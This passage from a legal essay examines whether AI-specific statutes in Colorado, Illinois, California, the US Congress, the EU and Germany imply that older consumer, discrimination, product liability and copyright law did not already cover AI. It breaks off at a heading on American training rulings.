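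Under Recital 63 of the AI Act, a system's classification as "high-risk" does not indicate that using it is lawful under other EU or national law. High-risk systems include hiring software and certain lie detectors that police use, and companies may sell them if they meet requirements on matters such as testing and human oversight. If a country forbids its police to use lie detectors, they still may not use one that meets all of these requirements.

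Unlike the vitamin company, a company that misread the high-risk rules would accept that older law once applied, but would treat compliance with the new law as permission to ignore the older law. Legislatures that want to keep their older laws intact have reason to guard against both arguments.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a 2026 law on software that influences important decisions about people, provides that nothing in it "limits or reduces any existing rights or remedies", including those under the state's anti-discrimination act, consumer protection act and product liability law. Under the law, a company's compliance is no defense to breaking another law, and using automated technology does not excuse a violation of state or federal law.

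As Justice Breyer pointed out in *AMG*, a clause that preserves existing rights does not establish which rights exist. Colorado's clause is still some evidence that product liability law can apply to decision software, because legislators would have had little reason to list that law if they were sure it never could.

### Colorado's two laws

Senate Bill 26-189 replaced SB 24-205, Colorado's broad 2024 AI act. The earlier act would have required developers of high-risk systems, and the businesses using them, to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". It defined that term as "unlawful differential treatment or impact", which makes sense only if some law already made the treatment or impact unlawful.

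The 2024 act never took effect. It was due to start on June 30, 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on April 27, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) gives its start date as January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it.

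The replacement drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes. It instead imposes duties to inform people and to reconsider decisions. For example, a landlord that uses screening software to help choose tenants must tell applicants about it. If the landlord rejects someone, it must explain the software's role within 30 days. It must also offer a way to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, a review by a person with the authority to change the decision.

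Colorado's General Assembly provided that software developers and deployers (the businesses that use the software) may be liable under state anti-discrimination laws for decisions that the software materially influenced. The dropped duty therefore does not mean that Colorado now tolerates discrimination by software.

That provision could still weaken the claims of applicants rejected by software in 2026, because the new law applies only to decisions made from January 1, 2027. A software vendor could argue that developers were not liable for discrimination before then, since the legislature would otherwise have had no need to mention them. The applicant could reply that the same section repeatedly refers to violations of "existing law". A judge could also follow the Ninth Circuit's approach in *Judd* and decide, without relying on the new law, whether the older anti-discrimination act covers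 vendors.

Another provision may narrow the older law directly. In a discrimination suit over automated decisions, a developer is liable "only to the extent that" a customer used the software in a way the developer intended, advertised, configured or otherwise provided for. Suppose a vendor sells software to rank job applicants for interviews, and an employer uses it to choose whom to lay off. If the older anti-discrimination act would have made the vendor liable for that foreseeable misuse, the new limit seems to bar the claim, despite the provision against reducing existing rights. The section also preserves any liability that is "separate and apart from" liability under the section, so a worker would argue that her claim arises under the older act alone. Colorado's courts will have to decide which provision prevails.

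The exclusions in the law show that the negative implication is a poor general rule. The law's definition of automated decision-making technology excludes calculators, as well as spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning. Nobody would conclude from this that an employer may use a spreadsheet to reject older applicants. The law also excludes chatbots that only provide information or recommendations, if they are not marketed or intended for consequential decisions and a usage policy forbids that use. With such a policy, the vitamin company's false nurse would probably fall outside the new law, but Colorado's consumer protection act would still apply to it.

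The attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation of the new law before suing, a requirement that expires in 2030. In the hypothetical based on *AMG*, a company cited a similar waiting period to resist faster remedies under an older statute. A Colorado company would have a harder time making that argument because the legislature specifically preserved remedies under the consumer protection act.

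### AI written into general statutes

House Bill 3773, effective January 1, 2026, added AI rules to the employment article of an existing statute, the Illinois Human Rights Act. Employers may not use AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination", or use ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected characteristic. They must also notify employees when they use AI for purposes such as hiring, promotion or discipline.

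The notice requirement is new, but the ban on discriminatory AI overlaps with the act's older ban on employment discrimination, which is not limited to human decisions. An employer defending a 2025 decision might point to the word "effect" and argue that Illinois did not previously recognize disparate impact claims. A judge would have to resolve that question by examining the older text and any rulings on unequal effects, including those about written tests or height requirements, regardless of whether the employer used AI.

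The new wording also gives defendants an argument against job applicants who sue. It mentions recruitment and hiring but forbids discriminatory effects on "employees". Workday used a similar word in the federal age discrimination statute to argue that applicants could not sue. An Illinois applicant would reply that recruitment and hiring software evaluates applicants, so the legislature must have meant to protect them.

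The Illinois Human Rights Act forbids discrimination in employment, housing, credit and public accommodations, but HB 3773 added AI wording only to the employment article. Landlords who use screening software could therefore cite *Gross* to argue that the legislature meant to leave AI out of the housing article. A sentence disclaiming any inference about the other articles would have prevented that argument.

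California's AB 1008, a 2024 amendment to the state's consumer privacy act, looks more like a pure clarification. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation*, it provides that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". The act already protected personal information without requiring it to be in any particular format. The amendment gives an example of where such information may be found, much as "including by means of AI" gives an example of a way to deceive.

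California's AB 489 comes closest to the case of the false nurse. Older state laws forbid people without a license to use titles such as "registered nurse". The Future of Privacy Forum describes AB 489 as giving regulators authority to enforce these protections against companies whose AI claims to be a licensed health professional. This suggests that regulators lacked that authority before, and they may have. A law against using a title without a license applies most naturally to a person who claims the title, and less clearly to a company whose software does. The ban on deceptive practices applies whether a person or software claimed the title, as long as the company deceived its customer. AB 489 may therefore have filled a gap in licensing law, but that would not mean consumer law had the same gap.

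### Separate duties for the largest developers

Illinois SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, regulates companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train AI models with very large amounts of computing power. According to *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* (2026), an article on the legal marketing site Legal Examiner, these developers must publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or 24 if the danger is imminent. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, so an injured person has to rely on older law such as negligence, product liability or employment discrimination.

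The audits and incident reports, like the yearly reports in California's SB 243, hardly overlap with older law, so they give a court little reason to draw a negative implication. SB 315 does not specify when a company must compensate someone injured by its chatbot. If the new law had displaced negligence claims, people injured by the most powerful AI systems would have fewer rights than people injured by a household appliance.

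A legislature can decline to create a right to sue over a missing audit report without abolishing the right to sue over an injury. A developer therefore can't show that the legislature decided individuals should not sue over AI just by pointing out that the statute gives them no right to sue.

Injured people may misunderstand the law. Someone who reads only Legal Examiner's headline could easily decide that she has no case, even though the article describes pending suits against health insurers and an employer over automated decisions. If enough people made that mistake, Illinois's new law would lead to fewer claims under older law, even though courts would decide those claims the same way.

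### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced S. 2937 on September 29, 2025. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would let injured people sue AI developers in federal court if they could prove any of the following:

- The developer was careless in designing the system.
- The developer was careless about instructions or warnings.
- The system did not match an express promise about it.
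- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer distributed it.

Only the last of these is strict liability. The bill counts physical injury, financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress as harm. It would also stop developers from using their terms of service to waive users' rights or unreasonably limit liability.

The AI LEAD Act's first finding states that AI systems "are products". The present tense suggests that the sponsors were describing what AI systems already are rather than creating a new category. A company could answer with another finding, in which the sponsors complain of "unpredictable allocations of liability", which implies that they thought existing law was unsettled. Neither finding is a declaratory clause. The bill does not specify whether AI systems were already products under state law, and neither does the sponsors' summary, the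 Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*.

For many injured users, that omission would matter less than the effective date. The bill applies to any suit filed under it after enactment, even if the harm occurred earlier. *Landgraf* requires this kind of express statement for a law to apply retroactively. A user injured by a chatbot in 2025 could bring a federal claim without first persuading a judge that the older law treated chatbots as products. She would have four years to sue from when she discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause.

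A plaintiff who had already sued under state law would still need a ruling on that law unless she also filed a claim under the new federal act. In the state case, OpenAI could argue that Congress would not have made the act retroactive if it had thought existing law covered AI. The plaintiff could answer that the federal right to sue would be new even if every state already treated chatbots as products. Product liability is mostly state law, so Congress would need to specify which past injuries the federal claim covered.

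The bill would displace state law "only where State law conflicts" with it, and it expressly lets states provide stronger protection. For example, a state could keep a test that makes it easier to prove a product defective. These provisions protect both general and AI-specific state laws, which is unusual among federal AI proposals.

### A veto that put existing law first

On October 13, 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 771, a bill on social media algorithms. State laws already forbid violence or intimidation that interferes with others' rights or is motivated by characteristics such as race. Under the bill, platforms would have faced civil penalties for violating those laws through algorithms that deliver content to users, or for aiding such violations, according to the official digest reproduced by Plural Policy. The Washington Times (2025) put the penalties at $1 million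 per threat in some cases. The veto stood even though the Assembly had passed the bill by 51 votes to 2 and the Senate had given final approval by 30 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB771*.

In his veto message, Newsom called the bill "premature". According to The Washington Times, he wrote that the state should first find out how well its current civil rights laws deal with violations committed through algorithms, and strengthen the laws if they "prove inadequate".

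His reasoning differs from the vitamin company's and from that of writers who think existing law is enough. He took no position on whether the civil rights laws covered the platforms' algorithms, and he did not want to legislate until someone had found out. This approach avoids giving defendants a new statute to cite as proof of a gap. But it depends on somebody bringing the test cases, and a person who received threats online may not be able to afford years of litigation against a social media company.

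Newsom's words do not support citing his veto of SB 771 as evidence that existing law does not cover platforms. The bill's failure is also weak evidence about older statutes, for the reasons that led courts to disregard failed bills in *Wyndham* and *Mobley*. Newsom signed AB 316 the same month, so he did not oppose every law that overlaps with older rules. AB 316 removes one defense, whereas SB 771 would have added large penalties, so the two bills had very different consequences if existing law turned out to be sufficient.

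### The price of naming AI

A state that names AI in a statute also risks federal preemption, which it would avoid by relying on its general law. Many federal proposals would stop states from enforcing AI laws but exempt laws that are "generally applicable". Bullock writes that all anyone can say for certain is that the phrase describes a law that does not single out AI. A law that requires AI companies to publish safety plans would probably not qualify. Nobody knows how courts would treat a neutral law that burdens AI more than other technologies, and Bullock found little help in earlier preemption rulings.

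The exception for generally applicable laws could be narrow. The House version of the 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate later struck. That version spared requirements under a generally applicable law only if the law treated AI the same way as comparable systems that do not use it.

The table shows what would probably remain of five laws if Congress enacted a broad ban on state AI laws, with an exception for general laws, and courts read the ban to displace any provision that names AI.

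| Provision at risk | General law that would remain | What the state would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Utah's no-defense clause | Consumer protection statutes | A quick answer to companies that blame generative AI |
| California's AB 316 | Negligence and other injury law | The same, for all AI and civil suits generally |
| AI wording in Illinois HB 3773 | The rest of the Human Rights Act | Notice to employees, the ZIP code rule and the express test of effects |
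| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Anti-discrimination and consumer protection acts | Explanations, human review and the express reference to developers |
| Illinois SB 315 | Negligence and product liability | Audits, safety frameworks and incident reports |

If a state loses a provision that only clarifies older law, its law should change little, because the older law would still cover the same conduct. The change would be much greater if the provision created new duties, such as the audits in SB 315.

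The danger is greater if a court also accepts the negative implication. A company could first argue that Illinois's employment amendment proves the older text did not cover AI, and then that Congress has displaced the amendment. If both arguments succeeded, a rejected worker would have no state-law claim, even though she might have had one if the legislature had never mentioned AI. Courts have good reasons to reject the first argument, but a company risks little by making it.

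States could reduce the risk by using neutral wording, such as "by any means, whether or not a human is directly involved" instead of "including by means of AI". That wording would cover a chatbot, a recorded message and a vending machine. But the disagreement over how to classify Tennessee's ELVIS Act suggests that neutral wording may not be enough if people know the legislature had AI in mind.

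Congress had not enacted a general ban on state AI laws by early December 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft bill described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That phrase seems to fit the audits in Illinois SB 315 far better than the rules in HB 3773, which govern employers that use AI. AB 316 is harder to place because it covers defendants who developed AI as well as those who used it.

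A Senate draft reported in September appears to go further. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models. If Congress passed it, whether a clause like Utah's survived would depend on the definition of a state "AI law".

The Trump administration has also tried to restrain state AI laws without new legislation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025. A president can't displace state law simply by opposing it, and an agency needs authority from Congress to override it.

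Any proposal that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the midterm elections won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard. Legislators drafting state AI bills for 2027 therefore can't yet know whether a clause that names AI will outlast the general statute it was meant to clarify.

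## The EU decision to name software as a product

The AI LEAD Act is still a bill, but the EU has already passed a law that names software, including AI systems, as a product. Since 1985, an EU directive (a law that member states implement through their own laws) has made manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products. In October 2024, the EU adopted a replacement, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive (EU) 2024/2853). Member states have until December 9, 2026, to implement it.

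A company sued over an older program can now use the vitamin company's argument and claim that the 1985 definition of a product must have left software out, since the EU had to add it in 2024.

### Two definitions and the word "clarified"

Article 2 of the 1985 directive defined a product as "all movables", which in property law means roughly everything except land and buildings. It added that electricity is a product. Article 4 of the new directive keeps "all movables" and specifies that the term includes electricity, raw materials, software, and digital manufacturing files such as templates for 3D printers.

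The lawmakers gave their reasons in the recitals. They blamed new technologies, including AI, for "inconsistencies and legal uncertainty", especially over the meaning of "product" (recital 3). They saw a need to "clarify basic notions and concepts" (recital 4), and considered the changes extensive enough to replace the old directive instead of amending it (recital 5). They wrote that no-fault liability should apply to "all movables, including software" (recital 6). They were most explicit in recital 13, where they wrote that, to remove doubt, it "should be clarified in this Directive that software is a product", whether a customer stores it on a device, uses it through the cloud or subscribes to it as a service.

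An injured person would quote the word "clarified" to argue that software already counted as a product under the old law. The company would reply that the next words are "in this Directive", so the lawmakers were settling the meaning of the new law without commenting on the old one.

The lawmakers' other uses of "clarify" support the injured person's case. In recital 16 they wrote that it "should be clarified" that electricity is a product, although the 1985 directive had expressly included it. So naming something in the new directive doesn't by itself show that the old one excluded it. In recital 17, where the lawmakers wanted to add liability, they used a different verb. They found it necessary to "extend" no-fault liability to digital services that a product needs in order to work, such as live traffic data for a navigation system.

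This contrast would be stronger evidence if EU institutions had kept to it. The European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*, an official summary of the negotiations, says the Commission's 2022 proposal "clarifies" that software is a product, but describes the final deal as "extending" the definition to software. The summary records no disagreement over software that would explain the change. Whoever wrote it probably did not consider that a defendant could cite "extending" to argue that the old definition excluded software.

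### Whether "movables" already included software

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, said in 1988 that the 1985 directive covered software. Lord Cockfield gave that answer for the Commission in reply to Gijs de Vries, a member of the European Parliament, and explained that the directive's definition of a product included all movables. The Commission had proposed the directive, so its answer deserves some weight, though it does not bind courts. In the tobacco case, the FDA's long record of disclaiming authority helped the companies, but a software company would face an official record that began with the Commission saying the directive applied.

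In a 2020 report on AI and liability, the Commission called the definition of a product broad but suggested that its scope could be clarified. It thereby admitted doubt about software's status, but it did not withdraw its earlier answer.

Under the American test in *Levy*, this history would help the injured person because the old word was ambiguous, the new wording fits it, and the Commission had already interpreted it the same way. The First Circuit considers how quickly lawmakers acted, which would count against her because 36 years passed between the Commission's answer and the new definition. EU judges would instead consider the wording, context and purpose of the 1985 directive, and a national court that was unsure could ask the Court of Justice of the European Union for a ruling.

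*Software providers beware*, an article by the German product liability lawyer Kiefer, confirms that lawyers disputed whether software was a product. Much of the disagreement was over whether a movable has to be tangible, and both sides could use the 1985 law's reference to electricity. One side could argue that lawmakers thought they had to name electricity because it is intangible, which suggests that they left out the intangible things they didn't name. The other could argue that if electricity can be a product, products don't have to be tangible.

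Gerhard Wagner, a German scholar of tort law, has argued that software should count as a product whether or not it comes on a physical medium. A faulty program is as dangerous when downloaded as it is on a disk, and the manufacturer is equally able to prevent the fault. Lawyers who prefer the narrower view can point to the 1985 preamble, which refers to movables that are "industrially produced" and so suggests factory goods. But that phrase doesn't settle much, because distributing identical copies of a program to a million customers is more like industrial production than custom work.

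The national laws implementing the directive defined products differently. Germany's 1989 product liability act used the term *bewegliche Sache*, or movable thing, and the German civil code defines a thing as a physical object. Austria's act expressly required products other than energy to be tangible. French law uses *bien meuble*, or movable property, and French lawyers are used to the idea that a movable can be intangible. Estonia included computer software in its statutory definition long before the EU did. A defendant arguing that software was not a product therefore had a much better textual case in Austria than in Estonia.

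### Embedded, downloaded and remote software

The method of supply also affected how strong the argument was.

Software inside a physical product caused the least difficulty. If faulty code makes a car brake too late, the car is defective, and a car is clearly a movable. In 2009 Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard a claim by a driver whose BMW had fired its side airbags when he drove over potholes. The question was whether the car offered the safety people could expect, and the court could address it without deciding whether the airbag controller's code was itself a product.

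Even before the reform, a passenger injured because of faulty software in an autonomous vehicle could sue the carmaker over the car. The reform makes it much easier for her to sue the company that wrote the software as well, because the new directive treats that company as the manufacturer of a component. News coverage can obscure the earlier claim. According to heise online's *Update for liability law*, product liability law "will apply directly in the future" if such software causes an accident, so a reader might conclude that the passenger previously had no product liability claim.

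Downloaded software is harder to classify because the customer receives no physical object. The best evidence that the 1985 product liability directive covered it is *The Software Incubator* (2021), a case about a 1986 directive on commercial agents, who arrange sales for other businesses. The Court of Justice held that a "sale of goods" under the 1986 directive could include software that a customer downloads with a perpetual license. The two directives are only a year apart, and it would be a little odd if a download could be "goods" in one but not a "movable" in the other. However, the Court did not interpret the product liability directive, which is meant to compensate injured people rather than protect agents' commissions.

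The injured person's case is weakest for software that runs on the company's own servers, as most chatbots do. The customer never gets a copy, so the company can argue that it provides a service, much as OpenAI does in American courts. Germany's Federal Court of Justice gave a possible answer in a 2006 contract case. It reasoned that even a program that customers use over the internet must be stored on a physical medium to run, and so is a thing that a company can rent out. A judge could apply that reasoning to product liability, but the contract ruling doesn't require it.

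### What *Krone* decided

The Court of Justice came closest to the issue in *Krone* (C-65/20), decided in June 2021. An Austrian newspaper had printed a column recommending grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column told readers to leave the horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who left it on for about three hours had a toxic skin reaction and sued the publisher.

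The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. The advice was a service, which the 1985 directive did not cover. The paper was safe, and printing the advice on it did not make the advice a characteristic of the paper.

*Krone* concerned a column, which informs a reader who then decides whether to follow it. A software company could cite the ruling as proof that the old directive excluded everything intangible, but a program can make a machine act without anyone reading anything. The lawmakers of 2024 kept this distinction in recital 13, where they excluded information, such as the contents of an e-book, but included software, which they described as capable of causing damage "through its execution".

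Chatbots fall awkwardly between software and information. Suppose a chatbot recommends applying horseradish for three hours, and a user who follows the advice is injured. The chatbot's maker would say that bad advice is information, as in *Krone*. The user would answer that a columnist wrote the newspaper's advice, whereas the software itself produced the chatbot's. The Florida court in *Garcia* had a similar problem separating an app's design from the ideas its characters expressed. The new directive doesn't resolve this problem. If a chatbot posing as a nurse misleads a customer in 2027, the customer could still face this defense in Europe, even though the chatbot is clearly software.

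### Clarifications and additions

Besides naming software in the definition of a product, the directive made many other changes, some of which clearly created new law. An annex matches each old article with its successor. It pairs the old definition of a product with the new one, but lists no 1985 counterpart for disclosure of evidence, the presumptions of defect or compensation for lost data. Matched articles can still differ in substance, so the annex is better evidence that the unmatched provisions are new than that the matched ones changed nothing.

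| Provision in the new directive | Relation to the 1985 law | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity is a product | Already in the definition | Restatement |
| Software is a product | Lawyers disagreed | Arguable clarification, weakest for remote software |
| Personal injury includes medically recognized psychological harm | The directive did not mention it | Arguable clarification |
| A court may find a defect because other items in the same production series were defective | The Court of Justice had allowed this in 2015, in a case on implanted heart devices | Restatement of case law |
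| Digital services that a product needs count as components | The lawmakers chose the word "extend" | Addition |
| Compensation for destroyed or corrupted private data | No counterpart | Addition |
| Disclosure of evidence | No counterpart | Addition |
| Presumptions of defect and causation | No counterpart | Addition |
| Liability for defects that arise after release from updates the manufacturer controls | A manufacturer could escape liability for a defect that arose after release | Addition |

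The rules on evidence may help injured people more than the new definition does. Under both directives, the claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Under Article 9 of the new directive, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has. Under Article 10, the court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned.

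Another presumption seems designed for cases about AI. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works to show that proof is this difficult. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

These additions weaken the company's claim that the EU would have had no reason to pass a new law if software was already a product. Even if everyone had agreed since 1985 that software was a product, the EU would have had good reasons to write rules on disclosure, data and updates. Lawmakers would also naturally have clarified a disputed definition once they had decided to replace the whole directive. The Third Circuit gave much the same answer to the hotel company's argument in *Wyndham*.

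The directive rules out a comparable inference about products. Under Article 7(3), a product is not defective merely because its manufacturer later releases a better one, including an update. The directive has no similar rule that a better legal definition doesn't prove the earlier one was defective.

### The same program before and after December 9

Suppose a German software company sells an AI program that controls electric blankets made by other companies. Lena in Munich downloads a copy on November 20, 2026, and her neighbor Jonas downloads an identical one on January 15, 2027. On February 1 the same error overheats both blankets, and both neighbors suffer burns.

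| | Lena | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| Copy placed on the market | November 20, 2026 | January 15, 2027 |
| Date of injury | February 1, 2027 | February 1, 2027 |
| EU directive | 1985 | 2024 |
| Is the program a product? | She must persuade the court that it is | Yes |
| New rules on disclosure and presumptions | Not available | Available |

Which law applies depends on when the company *placed* the product *on the market*, not on when the injury happened. A company places a product on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU as part of its business. The Commission's guidance on product safety law applies that term to each individual item, not to a whole product model. If courts treat downloads the same way, the old law covers Lena's copy and the new law covers Jonas's.

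Lena, unlike Jonas, needs to discuss what "movable" meant in 1985. The company will tell her court that the EU's decision to name software proves that her copy was not a product. It may add that if the new definition only clarified the law, the EU could have applied it immediately. But the start date covers the entire directive, including disclosure rules that would have been unfair to impose on past sales, so it is no evidence of what the lawmakers thought about the definition. As with the harassment bill in *Judd*, a court would have to consider the change to the definition separately from the changes around it.

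If Lena loses on this point, she can still sue the software company under ordinary German tort law, but she will need to show that it was at fault. Both directives preserve such claims.

Disputes like hers could continue for years. Under the 1985 directive, a claim expires ten years after the manufacturer put the product into circulation, so a program released in early December 2026 could lead to a lawsuit as late as 2036.

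The transitional articles also leave a one-day gap. The new directive applies to products placed on the market "after" December 9, 2026, while Article 21 preserves the old one for products placed on the market "before that date". Under a literal reading, a program released on December 9 falls under neither. Recital 63 excludes only earlier products from the new directive, which suggests that the lawmakers meant it to cover that day.

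An ordinary update in March 2027 would leave Lena's program under the old law. But a *substantial modification* makes it essentially a new product, which under recital 40 dates from the time of the change. An update or an AI system's continued learning can cause such a modification. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, alters an existing one or increases the risk.

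For a chatbot that runs on a company's servers, even the starting date is uncertain. The company delivers no copies, so it could argue that it placed the chatbot on the market once, when it opened the service to Europeans in, say, 2024. Someone who first used it in 2028 would then still have to rely on the 1985 definition, unless the company had substantially modified the system. A user could reply that replacing the underlying model was such a modification, which would give the company an incentive to show that its original risk assessment had foreseen the replacement. Until a court decides how these rules apply to continuously updated services, the old definition may matter for longer in chatbot cases than in Lena's.

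### How Germany describes the change

In February 2026 the German government sent parliament the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), a bill to replace the 1989 act. The official reasons attached to the bill describe software as included *zukünftig*, or in future. Software companies can quote this wording because it suggests that the 1989 act did not include software.

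The rest of the sentence weakens that inference. It says the bill will include software in future "regardless of the way it is supplied or used". That would be accurate even if the 1989 act already covered software on a disk or inside a machine, but not software in the cloud. The government used a stronger word, *erstmals* ("for the first time"), when it explained the inclusion of digital manufacturing files, but it did not use that word for software.

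The layout of the German definition helps a company more than the EU text does. The directive defines products as all movables, including software. Section 2 of the German bill lists movable things, electricity, software and digital manufacturing files as separate items. This fits the German view that a thing is a physical object, so a company could argue that software was never a "movable thing" under the 1989 act. Lena could reply that the 1989 act implemented a 1985 EU directive, so German courts must follow the EU meaning of "product" as far as the German wording allows, and the layout of a 2026 German list can't change that meaning.

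In the bill's reasons, the government rejects a negative implication on another subject, psychological harm. The new act expressly covers such harm, while Germany's general tort provision does not mention it. The government explained that it was only following the directive's wording, that German courts had long recognized psychological harm, and that the express mention permits no conclusions about liability rules that don't mention it. This is close to the "no inference" sentence in some American tax laws. The government could have written a similar sentence about software and the 1989 act, which would have helped Lena. The omission is weak evidence against her, though, because the courts had a settled position on psychological harm and none on software.

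Germany's parliament passed its law in time. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) gives October 8 as the date of the vote in the Bundestag, the lower house, and a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), announced that the bill had passed that week. Section 23 of the bill as introduced also closes the gap in the EU dates. It keeps the 1989 act for products released through December 8, so the new law covers those released on December 9.

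Much of the German discussion has treated the change as an expansion. A statement in the Deutscher Bundestag's collection of expert submissions discusses software and AI under a heading that means "expansion of the scope". Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, told readers of an Apple news site that the new law covers apps, software and AI systems from December 9. That is true, but a customer injured by an app in November could easily take it to mean she has no claim. Neither statement is an interpretation of the 1989 act, and a judge would have little reason to treat either as one.

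### What happens if a country is late

Austria is almost certain to miss the deadline. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on December 4 that public consultation on a draft act had ended on November 12 but the government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

An Austrian injured by a program released in January 2027 could therefore be in nearly the same position as Lena, even though the program came out after the EU's date. Under long-standing rulings of the Court of Justice, a person can't enforce a directive directly against a private company when her country has failed to implement it. Austrian judges would have to interpret the existing act in line with the new directive as far as the act's wording allows, but its requirement that products be tangible leaves them little room to include a download. She might be able to claim compensation from the Austrian state for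 implementing the directive late. Unless Austria makes its new act apply to earlier products, the meaning of the old definition will matter there for programs released well after December 9.

### The withdrawn AI liability proposal

The Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive on the same day in September 2022. It dealt with fault-based claims, which member states govern mostly through their own tort law. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. It would also have let them presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

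The withdrawn proposal would have made it easier to prove claims under national fault law, which would have been pointless if that law didn't already apply to AI. After the Commission withdrew it, people could still bring those claims, with the same difficulties of proof. A company might cite the withdrawal as a sign that Europe chose not to make anyone liable for harm from AI, but the proposal's purpose suggests otherwise.

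The withdrawal doesn't show that existing law is adequate either. The Commission cited a lack of agreement, and governments can oppose a proposal because they find it unnecessary, too burdensome or too weak. For the same reason, American courts distrust failed bills as evidence.

The withdrawal most hurt people whom the new product liability directive does not protect. Under recital 24, discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss do not by themselves create liability under that directive. A job applicant in Munich whom screening software rejects because of her age can't use the directive's disclosure rules or presumptions, even if the software is clearly a product. She has to rely on German discrimination law, EU data protection law and whatever help with evidence those laws provide.

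## Copyright law while legislatures and courts consider AI training

In disputes over deception, discrimination and defective products, defendants have mostly been the ones to cite a newer law as evidence of what earlier law didn't cover. In copyright, both sides can argue from a newer law, because copyright law broadly forbids copying and then allows exceptions. If a legislature tightens the ban to address AI, developers can argue that training was previously legal, and if it adds an exception, copyright holders can argue that training was previously infringement.

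Suppose a company copied a novel in 2024 to train a language model, and the novelist sued. If the legislature then requires licenses for training from 2027, the company will argue that nobody needed one before. If the legislature instead permits training unless the author objects, the novelist will argue that training must have been illegal before, since it needed an exception. The copying and the old statute are the same in both cases, so it would be strange if the legality of the 2024 copying depended on which law the legislature later chose.

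Both kinds of law also have ordinary explanations. A license requirement may add a fixed price or a collecting agency that the old law lacked. An exception may end a dispute or attach conditions, such as the author's right to object. A rule that only requires companies to disclose what they trained on offers little support to either side.

The novelist's argument is somewhat stronger in the UK and the EU than in the US. In the UK and the EU, copying a protected work is illegal unless it falls under a closed list of exceptions, so a new exception suggests that lawmakers could not find an existing one that clearly permitted the copying. American law has an open-ended exception, which may already have covered it.

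### Fair use and its neighbors

Under *fair use*, the open-ended exception, judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the work. They are more likely to excuse a use that is *transformative*, meaning it gives the material a new purpose or character.

Judges developed fair use in the nineteenth century, and Congress wrote it into the Copyright Act only in 1976. A House committee said that the new section was meant to restate the doctrine, "not to change, narrow, or enlarge it in any way". Its enactment therefore did not imply that copying could not be fair before 1976.

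In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), the Second Circuit also rejected an argument that a narrower exception displaced fair use. Several universities had let Google scan their library books, and a shared collection called HathiTrust made the text searchable. The Authors Guild sued, arguing that because section 108 of the Copyright Act lets libraries make copies in certain circumstances, libraries that went beyond it could not rely on fair use. The court disagreed because section 108 contains a savings clause for fair use. It then applied the four fair use factors and held that the search function was fair. The clause kept fair use available but did not establish that the search function qualified, which is consistent with what Justice Breyer later said about savings clauses in *AMG*.

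If Congress ever expressly permits some kinds of AI training, it could copy that clause. Without it, an author could argue that every kind of training the new section left out was infringing.

Congress provided another useful model in 1992, after some courts had become so protective of unpublished letters and manuscripts that biographers feared they could hardly quote them. It added a sentence to the fair use section saying that a work's being unpublished "shall not itself bar a finding of fair use". This corrected a misreading and left the outcome of each case to the judge. A sentence saying that using a work to train AI neither establishes nor rules out fair use would do the same, and neither side could easily treat it as an admission about earlier training.

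### The first American rulings on training

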